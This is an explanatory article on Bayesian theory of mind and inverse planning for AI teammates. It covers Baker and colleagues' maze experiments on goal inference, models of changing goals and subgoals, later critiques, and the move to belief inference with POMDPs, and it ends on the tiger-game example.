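# Bayesian theory of mind for AI agents that work in teams

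## What is theory of mind, and why would an AI teammate need it?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to people or other agents, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. People rely on it constantly and mostly without effort. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman walking down the street who suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may still be going to the same place but moving erratically. She may have changed her mind about where to go. Or she may have just finished an errand the onlooker didn't know about, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to her next one. All three explanations fit what the onlooker saw, but they lead to different predictions. An erratic walker will probably turn round again, a woman with a new destination will keep going, and a woman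 with letters to post may well stop at the same mailbox tomorrow.

Baker and his colleagues, cognitive scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that people choose among such explanations by inverse planning. The observer assumes that the other person acts roughly efficiently and works out which goal would lead an efficient planner to behave that way. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to inferring what a person believes and can see, and called it Bayesian theory of mind. Both models describe human judgement, but an AI agent can use the same computation to infer the goals and beliefs of the people and machines it works with.

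The term "theory of mind" comes from work on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to make predictions. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah films of a man struggling to reach bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly 21 times out of 24. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the man wanted, but conceded that this first experiment could not rule out simple familiarity with similar problems. The same doubt applies to machines. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop proceedings, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) describe a "ravine" between scientists and engineers over what counts as theory of mind and whether its biological basis matters for artificial agents.

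### Working with strangers

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of working well with partners, human or artificial, that one has never trained or planned with. Unlike a team that has trained together, these partners cannot settle roles and signals in advance. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a cyclist who falls in a park in a foreign country. Several bystanders rush to help, but they do not know who has a phone, who has first-aid training or who can run fast, and some of them share no language.

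*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes a setting in which the agent cannot coordinate with its partners beforehand or reprogram them. All the teammates share a common objective, though some may also have private objectives that do not conflict with it. Stone and colleagues proposed a test that follows from these assumptions. The test replaces a random member of a capable team with the candidate agent and records the team's score. After many rounds with different teams and tasks, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc partner. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the problem to language-model agents that have no shared training or agreed protocol and must coordinate in ordinary language.

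A good partner has to infer, predict and respond. Suppose one of the bystanders kneels and checks the cyclist's breathing. You infer that she knows first aid, predict that she will stay with him, and go to find a phone. Responding can also mean considering what your action will teach the other person. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which two agents, a "teacher" and a "learner", take turns pulling one of three levers. The teacher knows each lever's average reward. The learner doesn't know the averages, can't reach the best lever, and always pulls whichever of the other two has given the best rewards so far. The teacher can pull the best lever every time, or give up some reward now to show the learner which of the other two is worth pulling.

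Some evidence on whether teammates need theory of mind comes from people working with AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each person's prompts for signs of theory of mind. People with higher scores worked better with the AI but did no better alone, and when a person's score rose from one moment to the next, the AI's replies improved too. These results are correlational, both models are now old, and the scores measured only the humans' theory of mind. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people adapted to the AI but the models did not adapt to them. Their data cannot show whether a team would gain if the AI adapted too.

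*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to ASIST, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA that studied AI helpers meant to use theory of mind or something like it. The helpers could complete the interactions without it, and perhaps do best that way. A task requires theory of mind only when the partners have different information and the situation is too complicated for simpler rules. So a good team score does not by itself show that reasoning about minds produced it.

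### Bayes' rule

The onlooker in the street has several explanations and one piece of evidence. Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh the first against the second. For goals it reads:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen anything. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of those actions if the person has that goal. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to one, is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the actions.

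Baker and colleagues remark that sending a cook for two raw eggs is as useful for making a frittata as for making a soufflé. Suppose the restaurant sells three frittatas for every soufflé, so the priors are 0.75 for a frittata and 0.25 for a soufflé. Fetching eggs is equally likely under both goals, so it doesn't change these probabilities. Then the cook separates the whites from the yolks. Suppose a soufflé maker would do this with probability 0.9 and a frittata maker with probability 0.1. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.225 for the soufflé and 0.075 for the frittata. After rescaling, the soufflé has a posterior of 0.75, so this one action has reversed the odds. The likelihoods of further actions are multiplied in the same way, so the observer usually becomes more confident as it sees more.

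To predict the cook's next action, the observer works out how likely that action is under each goal and averages the probabilities, weighted by the posterior. If a soufflé maker reaches for the whisk with probability 0.8 and a frittata maker with probability 0.4, the forecast is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. That is perhaps high enough for a helpful partner to leave the whisk where it is.

The rule can assign probability only to possibilities in the hypothesis space, the list that the observer started with. If the cook is making meringues but the list holds only two other dishes, the observer will still divide all the probability between those two, and may become very sure of a wrong answer.

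Bayesian updating was already common in ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues call it the dominant approach among methods that sort partners into "types", where each type is a complete rule for how a partner behaves. Those rules, which supply the likelihoods for the update, came from hand-written programs or from data. Inverse planning gets its likelihoods from a model of planning instead.

### Planning, and how reliably people do it

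The usual description of a planning problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the states the world can be in, the actions available, the transitions (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) and the rewards or costs. The person acting can see the whole state. Baker and colleagues illustrate the MDP with golf. The state includes the ball's position and the number of strokes so far, an action is a choice of club and shot, the transitions describe the uncertainty about where the ball will land, and every stroke costs 1.

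A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "from the tee, nearly always use the driver". To find a good policy one needs action values. The value of taking action *a* in state *s*, written Q(s, a), is the expected value of the state that results, minus the cost of the action:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − C(a)

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state s′. In golf, that is minus the expected number of strokes remaining. If a drive leaves three more strokes on average and an iron shot leaves four, the drive has a value of −4 and the iron shot −5, because the shot itself also counts as a stroke.

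A perfect player would always drive. Real people do not always take the best option, so the model needs a way to let them slip. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an early version of the work, use the softmax rule:

P(a | s, goal) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Better actions are more likely, and the rationality parameter β sets how much more likely. At β = 0 the golfer picks between the two clubs at random. At β = 1 she drives about 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99%. The rule also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, which seems right for most people most of the time.

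These probabilities are the likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs. For each goal on the list, the observer solves the planning problem and calculates how probable the observed actions would have been. β therefore controls how much an observer can learn from behaviour. If β is zero, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so the posterior equals the prior. If β is very high, a single step in the wrong direction for a goal almost rules it out. When the woman in the street suddenly turns, an observer who assumes a high β will conclude that she has changed her destination, while one who assumes a low β can attribute the turn to noise.

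All of this is part of the observer's model. The woman doesn't need to calculate anything, as long as her behaviour roughly follows the softmax rule.

### Where the assumption of rationality comes from

The underlying idea, which Baker and colleagues call the principle of rationality, is that people tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given what they believe about the world. They credit it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's constitution and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how anybody can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world, then what it ought to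 want, and predict that it will act to get it. Dennett advises starting from perfect rationality and revising downward as circumstances dictate. The parameter β can be read as a crude numerical version of that revision, since it represents every departure from perfect rationality with a single number.

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra drew a simpler principle from experiments with infants. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) summarises the best known of these. Infants repeatedly watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle. After the rectangle was removed, they looked longer when the circle repeated its jump than when it took the new, straight path. Longer looking is the usual sign of surprise in such studies. A second group, who had seen the same jump with nothing in the way from the start, looked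 equally at both paths. The infants in the first group seem to have expected the shortest route to a goal rather than just more of the same movement.

Gergely and Csibra call this the teleological stance. It relates an action, a goal and the physical constraints, and it does not require the infant to think about minds. In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely list three inferences it allows. An observer can predict how the action will change when the obstacles change, identify the goal of an unfinished action, or infer from a jump that there must be a barrier out of view. An observer taking the teleological stance expects the action to be efficient in the world as it is, whereas one taking Dennett's intentional stance expects it to be efficient in the world as the agent believes it to be. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), Gergely and Csibra argue that both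 stances nevertheless rely on the same principle.

Baker and colleagues' 2009 model uses the simpler version. It assumes that the person sees everything relevant, so their beliefs match reality and an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) is enough to model them. Modeling someone who walks to a shop without knowing that it has closed requires a partially observable MDP, in which the person acts on uncertain beliefs about the state.

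### Other ways to read behaviour

Computer scientists were writing programs to recognise plans long before this. The classic programs stored a library of scripts and subtasks, and deduced a goal when the observed behaviour was necessary or sufficient for it. Such libraries can describe rich activities, but strict deduction cannot express that a goal is only probable. Later probabilistic versions allowed degrees of confidence, but they still needed someone to supply the probability of each action under each goal, or a large set of recorded behaviour from which to estimate it.

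Inverse reinforcement learning is much closer to inverse planning. It too assumes a rational agent and reasons backwards from behaviour, recovering the reward function (the numerical score for states of the world) that the agent appears to be maximising. Jara-Ettinger, in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, treats theory of mind as a case of it. Baker and colleagues see their own contribution as the kind of goals they consider and their comparison of the model's answers with human judgements, which had not been done for earlier models of this kind. People usually explain each other's behaviour by goals such as reaching an object, getting somewhere by a certain route, or doing one thing on the way to another, rather than by arbitrary reward functions. Inverse planning starts from such goals.

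The remaining option is to ignore goals and planning and learn from statistics which behaviour tends to follow which. This works well for routines. Premack and Woodruff accepted that people rely on association in familiar situations, and objected only to the claim that association was enough. Csibra and Gergely make the same point about infants, since a record of which actions have led to which outcomes doesn't help with an action the infant has never seen. Similarly, an assistant that has only learned that everyone in a building turns left out of the lift has no basis for predicting what they will do when the left corridor is closed, whereas a model that includes people's destinations can predict their detour by planning a new route.

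Neural networks have blurred this distinction, because a network can learn to output goals as well as movements. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains one for the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The network uses what it observes to estimate the probability of each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion from the pile. The list is specific to the game, and training depends on correct labels, which the game provides but a real kitchen would not. Training can also take a lot of data. Jara-Ettinger cites a leading network of its day that needed 32 million training examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant learning that way would have to get through almost 175,000 labelled episodes a day. That figure describes one early system, and Jara-Ettinger noted that more specialised networks were already reducing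 the amount of data needed. Once trained, a network is fast, whereas inverse planning has to solve a planning problem for every goal it considers.

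## How does inverse planning work out a goal from someone's actions?

In their 2009 study, Baker and colleagues kept the planning problems small enough to solve exactly for every goal. They showed people animations of a dot moving around a simple maze, asked where it was heading, and compared the answers with the probabilities from inverse planning. They tried several versions of the model, which all treat planning the same way but differ in whether they assume a person keeps the same goal throughout, may change it on the way, or may have an errand to do first.

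### The maze as a planning problem

The maze is a grid of squares seen from above, with walls that block movement. The state consists of the positions of the dot, the walls and the possible goals. At each step the dot can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares or stay where it is, and its moves always succeed. Moving north, south, east or west costs 1, and so does staying put. A diagonal step costs √2, about 1.41, because it covers more ground. The costs stop when the dot reaches its goal.

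Suppose the goal is seven columns to the right and four rows up, with no wall in the way. The shortest path has four diagonal steps and three straight ones, and is about 8.7 squares long. A dot that went seven squares across and then four up would travel 11 squares.

To apply the softmax rule, the observer needs the value V(s) of every square. Baker's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), gives a procedure for calculating these values. The goal square has a value of 0, and the other squares start with a guess. Since moves always succeed, the value of an action is the value of the next square minus the penalty for the step. The softmax rule turns these action values into probabilities, and the average of the action values, weighted by those probabilities, becomes the new estimate of V(s). The computer repeats this for every square until the values barely change. Because the average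 includes poor moves as well as good ones, the final values allow for mistakes the person will probably make later.

This gives the probability of every step from every square for one goal. Once the observer has done the same for the other goals, Bayes' rule for a whole path becomes:

P(goal | path, maze) ∝ P(goal | maze) × P(a₁ | s₁, goal) × P(a₂ | s₂, goal) × …

Here a₁ is the first action and s₁ is the square the dot was on when it took that action. A step is evidence about the goal only in comparison with the other steps possible from that square, so the same movement can support different conclusions in different mazes. In some of Baker and colleagues' animations, the dot went round the end of a wall and then turned towards a goal marked B. When the wall was solid, the dot had to go round it, so people could infer little from this about whether it wanted B or another goal, A. When the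 wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, people gave B a much lower probability while the dot was going round, because a dot that wanted B would have gone through the gap.

The observer predicts the dot's next moves as it predicted the cook's, by averaging over the goals:

P(new actions | old actions, maze) = Σ P(new actions | goal, maze) × P(goal | old actions, maze)

Inverse planning works even when the dot is on a square where the observer has never seen it, because the model can plan a route to each goal from any square.

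### Four assumptions about goals

The prior still has to specify what form a goal takes. In the simplest version, M1, the person has one goal and pursues it until she reaches it. M1 can explain a detour, or a sudden turn like the one the woman in the street made, only as noise, which means giving the person a low β.

In M2, goals can change. After each action there is a probability γ that the person's goal is chosen afresh. The exact rule matters here, because "afresh" includes the possibility of picking the old goal again. According to the appendix that Baker reproduces in his thesis, the person keeps her goal with probability 1 − γ and otherwise draws one from the full list. Before the observer sees the next step, the probability of each goal is therefore:

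P(goal now) = (1 − γ) × P(goal at the last step) + γ × P₀(goal)

New goals come from the distribution P₀, which usually makes them all equally likely. With γ = 0.25, the chance that the goal actually changes after each step is 12.5% with two goals and about 17% with three. When γ is 0, M2 is the same as M1. As γ rises, the model discounts old evidence faster.

*Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) instead defines γ as the probability of changing to a *different* goal, so the same γ means more switching than in the 2009 paper. The model labels are also reversed. In the 2007 paper, M2 has subgoals and M3 has changing goals.

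M3, in the 2009 numbering, keeps the final goal fixed but lets the person visit somewhere else first, like the woman who had a letter to post. With probability κ, the person has a subgoal, which can be any square in the maze. The model splits the path at the subgoal and scores each part by how efficiently it reaches its destination.

A model that can put a subgoal anywhere could explain almost any deviation in a path, but Bayes' rule limits this because each possible subgoal has a low prior probability. Suppose the maze has 100 squares and κ is 0.5. The prior probability of no subgoal is then 0.5, and that of a subgoal on any particular square is 0.005, a hundred times lower. Suppose also that each time a person walks through a certain square, her path is 7 times as probable if that square is her subgoal as if she has none. After one such walk, the odds still favor no subgoal by 100 to 7.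 After two, they favor it by about 2 to 1, and after three, they favor the subgoal by more than 3 to 1. Fewer walks are needed when the detour is longer.

Infants seem to make a similar inference. Baker and colleagues, in the early version of their work, discuss an experiment by György Gergely and his colleagues in which infants watched an adult switch on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. When the adult's hands were free, most infants used their own foreheads a week later. When she was holding a blanket around herself, only a few did, and the rest used their hands. The infants may have inferred that if she used her head when her hands were free, using her head was part of the goal.

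The remaining version, H, represents the simple rule of thumb that the goal is probably whatever the dot has just moved towards. Psychologists had proposed that people use such cues to decide whether a movement is intentional. Baker and colleagues wrote H as M2 with γ = 1, so the goal is drawn afresh at every step and only the latest step counts.

H is a rather sophisticated rule of thumb because it still uses the planning model to judge the latest step, so it takes account of walls and the shortest way round them. Comparing M2 with H tests whether people combine evidence from the whole path, but not whether they could manage without a planning model, for example by extending the dot's heading in a straight line.

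### A worked example

Suppose a person may be going to A or to B, and the observer starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. A wall with a gap in it stands in front of the person. Going round the wall takes 2 units less effort than going through the gap if she wants to reach A, and 2 units more if she wants to reach B.

With β = 2, the softmax rule gives someone who wants A a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.982, of going round. For someone who wants B, the probability is 0.018. The person goes round, and since the priors are equal, the posterior for A is 0.98. M1, M2 and H all give the same result so far, because there has been only one choice.

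Then she takes a step that is 2 units better than the alternative if she wants B, and 2 units worse if she wants A. In an open part of the maze, a step directly away from a goal wastes about 2 units, 1 to take the step and 1 to undo it.

M1 assumes that the same goal led to both choices. It multiplies 0.982 by 0.018 for A and 0.018 by 0.982 for B. The products are equal, so the probability of each goal returns to 0.50.

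M2 with γ = 0.25 first allows for a change of mind. Before the new step, the probability of A falls to 0.75 × 0.982 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.862, and B rises to 0.138. Multiplying by the likelihoods of the step gives 0.0155 for A and 0.136 for B. After rescaling, B has a probability of 0.90. (Under the 2007 rule, where a change always means a different goal, it would be 0.95.)

H ignores the choice at the wall and gives B 0.98.

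If the next step had been equally good for both goals, the differences would have been reversed. M1 would still give A a probability of 0.98, M2 would give it 0.86, and H would return to 0.50 for each goal. The table shows both cases and the results for a much lower β.

| What the observer sees after the person goes round the wall | β | M1 | M2 (γ = 0.25) | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step that favours B | 2 | 0.50 each | B 0.90 | B 0.98 |
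| A step that suits both equally | 2 | A 0.98 | A 0.86 | 0.50 each |
| A step that favours B | 0.5 | 0.50 each | B 0.57 | B 0.73 |
| A step that suits both equally | 0.5 | A 0.73 | A 0.67 | 0.50 each |

With β = 0.5, going round the wall gives A a probability of only 0.73, because even someone who wants B would go round more than a quarter of the time. A contrary step then moves M2's estimate barely past 0.5, and the observer needs a longer path to reach the same confidence.

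The gap between M1 and M2 grows with time. If the person has made ten choices that each favour A by 2 units, M1 needs ten equally strong choices in favour of B to get back to 0.50. M2 allows for a fresh draw before each new step, so its probability for A never exceeds 0.875 going into the step, and a single clear step towards B always raises B's probability to at least 0.88. An assistant built on M1 would keep fetching things for a job its partner had abandoned some time ago. Detecting a switch in a live task takes more than this, but γ is the basic ingredient.

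### Guessing the goal while the dot is moving

Sixteen people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took part in the first experiment. Baker and colleagues told them that the videos showed intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal, and that the aliens could pass through gaps in walls but not through the walls. Each video showed a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three possible goals marked A, B and C. A and B were always in the right-hand corners, while C appeared in one of four places. The wall was either solid or had a gap.

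Each animation stopped before the alien reached any of the possible goals. Participants picked the most likely goal and rated how likely each of the others was compared with it, on a nine-point scale from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely". Many of the 99 animations were longer or shorter versions of the same path, so Baker and colleagues could see how people's judgments changed as the alien moved. They converted each person's ratings into probabilities that added up to one, then averaged them across people.

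They measured each model by the correlation between its probabilities and these averages, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. To avoid favoring models with an extra parameter, they chose the parameters using a random sample of the data, calculated the correlation on the rest, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table gives the average correlations for all three experiments.

| | Judging during the movement | Judging an earlier moment | Predicting a new route |
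|---|---|---|---|
| M1: one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2: goals can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3: subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H: latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment M2 beat H by 0.97 to 0.96. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.032) but tiny, and on its own it gives little reason to believe that people combine evidence over a whole path. H does so well because the two models make similar predictions for most of the animations. An alien taking the shortest path to A is usually stepping towards A, so its latest step and its whole path suggest the same goal.

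The exceptions are the animations in which the wall had a gap and the alien had just passed it. At the tenth step, its latest moves suited A and B equally well, but its route past the wall suited one better than the other. When it had gone round the wall instead of through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. M2's ratings were similar, while H's were almost equal for A and B, as in the second row of the worked example. If the eleventh step was also ambiguous, people continued to favour A. If it clearly led towards B, people's ratings immediately shifted to B, as did those of M2 and H, but M1 still rated A higher because of all the earlier moves.

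These trials account for all of H's large errors and most of M1's and M3's. They are better evidence than the overall correlations because they show people doing something that a rule based on the latest step cannot do. They also show people abandoning old evidence faster than a model with one fixed goal allows.

M1 fitted best with a β of 0.5, because the detours could only be explained as noise in that model. M2 fitted best with a β of 2 and a γ of 0.25, which describe a fairly efficient alien that occasionally changes its mind. The exact values weren't critical for M2, since every setting that Baker and colleagues tried gave a correlation above 0.9.

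### Judging an earlier moment

In the second experiment, another 16 people watched the longest version of each path. A red cross then marked an earlier point on the path, and the participants rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at that point. There were 95 of these trials.

The task separates the models because they use later evidence differently. In the earlier example, a person went round the wall and then stepped towards B, and the question now is what she wanted when she was at the wall. M1 allows only one goal for the whole path, so it gives the same probabilities for her goal at the wall as for her goal now, 0.50 each. If she takes another clear step towards B, M1 raises the probability of B to 0.98, which implies that she probably wanted B all along, even while she was taking the long way round.

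M2 scores each possible earlier goal by how well it fits both choices. The later step towards B has a probability of 0.14 if she wanted A at the wall, mostly because she could have changed her mind first, and 0.86 if she already wanted B. But she was 55 times as likely to go round the wall if she wanted A as if she wanted B. Together, these give a probability of 0.90 that she wanted A at the wall, even though the probability that she wants B now is also 0.90.

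People's answers also varied along the path. Their correlation with the model's answers was 0.95 for M2 and 0.91 for H, but only 0.57 for M1 and 0.58 for M3. M3 failed for the same reason as M1. Baker and colleagues had it report only the final goal, which doesn't change along a path. Perhaps it would have done better if it had instead reported the subgoal the alien was pursuing at the marked point.

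M2 now fit best with a β of 0.5 and a γ of 0.65. People responded as if these aliens acted more randomly and changed goals more often than those in the first experiment, although the paths were the same. Baker and colleagues suggest several reasons: the new instructions said that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go, the task was probably harder, and asking what an alien had in mind at an earlier moment may itself suggest that its goal later changed. The result is good evidence that people can reason about changing goals, but weaker evidence about how often they would do so without prompting.

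The 2007 paper reports two experiments with nearly the same design as those of 2009, each also with 16 people from MIT. Its changing-goal model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.98 and 0.95. The design and results are so close to those of 2009 that it would be unwise to count them as an independent replication. People's ratings during the movement also correlated at 0.89 with their later ratings of the same moments, so knowing how the path ended changed their judgements only slightly.

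### Predicting a new route

The last experiment, which asked people to make predictions, developed an idea from the early version of the work. In that version, 16 people watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese from four different starting points. In one condition the mouse always ran more or less directly to the cheese, while in the other it always ran first to the same unmarked spot in the middle of the box. The first run was identical in both conditions. After each run, people rated which of two routes the mouse was more likely to take from a new starting point. At first they all leaned towards the direct route, but those who kept seeing the mouse visit the spot became steadily more confident that it would do so again.

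In the 2009 version, 23 people watched aliens travel to a single marked goal. The eight conditions varied whether the paths were direct or indirect, whether the maze contained a wall, and whether the possible subgoal was near the final goal or far from it. In each condition, people saw four paths, one at a time. After each path, they rated two possible routes from a new starting point, one direct and one through the possible subgoal.

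Participants inferred a subgoal when the alien took a detour for no visible reason, but not when it had to go around a wall, even if all its paths passed through the same square. Their inference was stronger when the detour was longer and when more paths from different places passed through the same point. The model M3 reproduced these patterns, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with participants' judgments.

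M1 always predicts the direct route, regardless of the evidence, so its predictions had a correlation of −0.03. M2 and H model changing goals, but Baker and colleagues had to extend both models for them to make any predictions here. The extended models learn from the example paths how often the alien pursues each of the two places, but they can't learn the order. An alien that wants each place half of the time could visit the final goal first or go back and forth between the two, so both models scored only 0.54.

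Subgoals and changes of mind also lead to different predictions about a partner. If a colleague stops at the stockroom on the way to her bench every morning, a model with subgoals can predict that she will stop there tomorrow, even if she comes in by another door. A model that treats her detour as one change of mind and her departure from the stockroom as another has much less basis for predicting tomorrow's stop.

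### Why no single version wins everywhere

M2 did best in the first two experiments and M3 in the last. Baker and colleagues suggested that this was because people infer the *kind* of goal as well as the goal itself. After watching several aliens, a person would work out whether these creatures tend to change goals or make stops on the way to one, and then interpret the next alien's actions accordingly.

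To test this, they calculated how probable the aliens' paths were under each model, without using people's ratings, and averaged over all the possible goals and parameter values. In each experiment, the model under which the paths were most probable also matched people's judgements best. In the first experiment, the whole set of paths was about 16,000 times as probable under M2 as under M3. In the last, it was more probable under M3, by a far larger factor.

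The agreement is encouraging, but it concerns only the top-ranked models. In the first experiment, H explained the aliens' paths worst of the four models but matched people's judgements second best. The calculation also treats all the paths in an experiment as one body of evidence, whereas the participants saw them one at a time. None of the three experiments included a direct test, which would show two groups different kinds of alien and then give both groups the same ambiguous path.

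An AI agent's hypothesis space should therefore include more than one kind of goal. The agent can assign a prior to each of "one fixed goal", "may change her mind" and "has something to do first", and update these probabilities along with the others. This makes inference slower because there are more combinations to consider, and the agent must observe more behaviour to reach a firm conclusion.

### How far these results reach

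There were few participants, all from MIT. Each gave many ratings, so the averages are fairly precise for these people and these mazes, but they show little about how much people differ. Averaging can also make people look more like the model than they are. If ten out of sixteen people are certain of A and six are certain of B, their average rating for A is 0.63, although nobody holds that opinion. The correlation between the model and the averages would be the same if all sixteen had given A 0.63.

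Baker and colleagues also fitted the model's parameters separately in each experiment. They tested it on data that weren't used for the fitting, which guards against tuning the model to particular animations. This doesn't show that a single β and γ describe how people interpret behaviour in general, and the large change in their values between the first two experiments suggests that they don't. An agent in a real kitchen would have to learn suitable values for that kitchen or allow for uncertainty about them.

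The mazes also helped the model in other ways. People could see the whole room, and the instructions told them that the aliens were intelligent. In the first two experiments, the possible goals were also labelled on the screen. The model had the penalty for each step built in, along with the assumption that moves always succeed. Baker and colleagues argue that people bring such assumptions to the task, but say that further research should test this. Much other behaviour is less orderly than finding a way across a room, which they say people may do nearly optimally and may have had every reason to become good at interpreting in others.

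A close match also leaves open how people arrive at their answers. They may have a theory of how rational agents behave, or they may imagine themselves in the other person's place and see what they would do. The equations are the same in either case. In his thesis, Baker adds a third possibility, that people have learned which movements go with which goals by watching many others walk around. He proposes looking for situations where people's own behaviour differs from what they expect of others. Rebecca Saxe had already collected cases where people expect others to be more rational than people really are. Those cases count against the idea that people only imagine themselves in the other person's place, since someone who did that should expect others to make the same mistakes she does.

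A more important gap for an engineer is that the experiments measured the model's agreement with human observers, whereas an agent needs to be right about what its partner wants. The model can agree with the observers and still be wrong, because they may all make the same mistake. The experimenters drew the aliens' paths, so the aliens had no goals of their own to check the answers against.

### Later tests and challenges

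Some later work has found that the standard model matches people less well under certain conditions. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) looked at settings where many different plans lead to the same goal. In one example, inverse planning infers that a robot is heading for a green door, but people judge otherwise. A modified model, which still used inverse planning but added a bias related to how predictable a plan is, matched people's judgements better than the standard model. The standard model also got worse as the tasks became more complex, while the modified one did not. This casts doubt on how far the 2009 results generalize, since the mazes were simple and usually had only one or two sensible routes.

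*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) also gives evidence against the softmax rule, which treats every mistake as random noise. When people watched agents plan badly, a model of limited planning matched their guesses about the agents' goals better than a model based on random noise.

Other people can also change what an action means. Going to a lot of trouble normally suggests that someone wants the thing at the end of it, but a man who crosses town in the rain to share a meal with a close friend may not care much about the food. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) tested this kind of inference with stories about food. It asked 481 people how much someone wanted the food, and another 237 about both the desire and the physical cost. The closeness of the relationship changed both inferences, and only a model that included it reproduced the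 pattern. Inverse planning therefore has to account for relationships as well as the object and the distance to it, particularly if the agent will work among people who know each other.

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to extend inverse planning beyond mazes. Shah and colleagues object that earlier models treated people as points on a grid. The best route for a person in a wheelchair depends on the body and the ground as well as the map, though treating people as points may be enough to predict which way somebody will walk. Their model gives the agent a jointed body with two hands and simulates what happens to objects under gravity. It treats plans that take less energy as exponentially more probable, just as the softmax rule does for steps that take less effort.

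Physics can change which plan is easiest. For example, if a person wants two blocks on the table and one is resting on the other, the easiest plan may be to pull out the lower block and let the upper one fall. A planner that represents only hands and positions would move both. In a preregistered experiment by Shah and colleagues, 60 people judged which structure someone was trying to make with building blocks, or which action that person would take. Shah and colleagues' model matched people's judgments better than several simple measures of distance, a standard robot planner without the physics, and ChatGPT 5.0, a general-purpose model that OpenAI has since replaced. They found the same in a second setting, where people reasoned about obstacle courses.

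This supports the central idea of the 2009 study in a much richer setting, with nearly four times as many people as that study's first experiment. It doesn't settle whether people infer changing goals or subgoals, because Shah and colleagues were testing how people represent bodies and objects. The designers also still supplied the basic actions, such as picking up a block or putting it in place, and the structures to consider for each question.

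In all of these experiments, someone has to list the possible goals in advance. That is easy for a maze with three letters on it, but a person in a workshop could be trying to do any of thousands of things. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) proposes that the observer build the list while watching. The person's actions suggest a few candidate goals, and Bayesian inference then filters them. The observer no longer needs a complete list at the start, but it can still miss the right goal if nothing in the scene suggests it.

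## How can the model infer what someone believes as well as what they want?

In the mazes of the 2009 study, the dot could see everything, so the observer didn't have to infer its beliefs. People can seldom see everything. In 2011, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum published a first version of the model that includes beliefs. Their opening example is a student named Harold, who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday morning and finds the door locked. A model that infers only goals assumes he knew the library was closed, so it has to treat the whole trip as noise.

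The obvious explanation is that Harold wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open. He may instead have been almost sure it would be closed but needed the book so badly that he went anyway, which is more plausible at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box. A strong desire can make up for a weak belief, so the observer has to infer the two together.

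### Planning without seeing everything

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends an MDP with a list of observations the agent can make and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent doesn't know which state it is in, so it keeps a belief, which here means a probability for every possible state. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each observation and uses it to choose its actions.

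*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) uses a standard example called the tiger game. A player faces two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. She gains 10 if she opens the door to the prize and loses 100 if she opens the door to the tiger. She can also pay 1 to listen for a growl, which seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time.

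After one growl from the left, she believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is behind the left door. Opening the right door would then be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so she should listen again. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 0.97, and opening the right door is now worth about 6.7 on average. A player in an ordinary MDP would already know where the tiger was, so she would never give up reward to listen.

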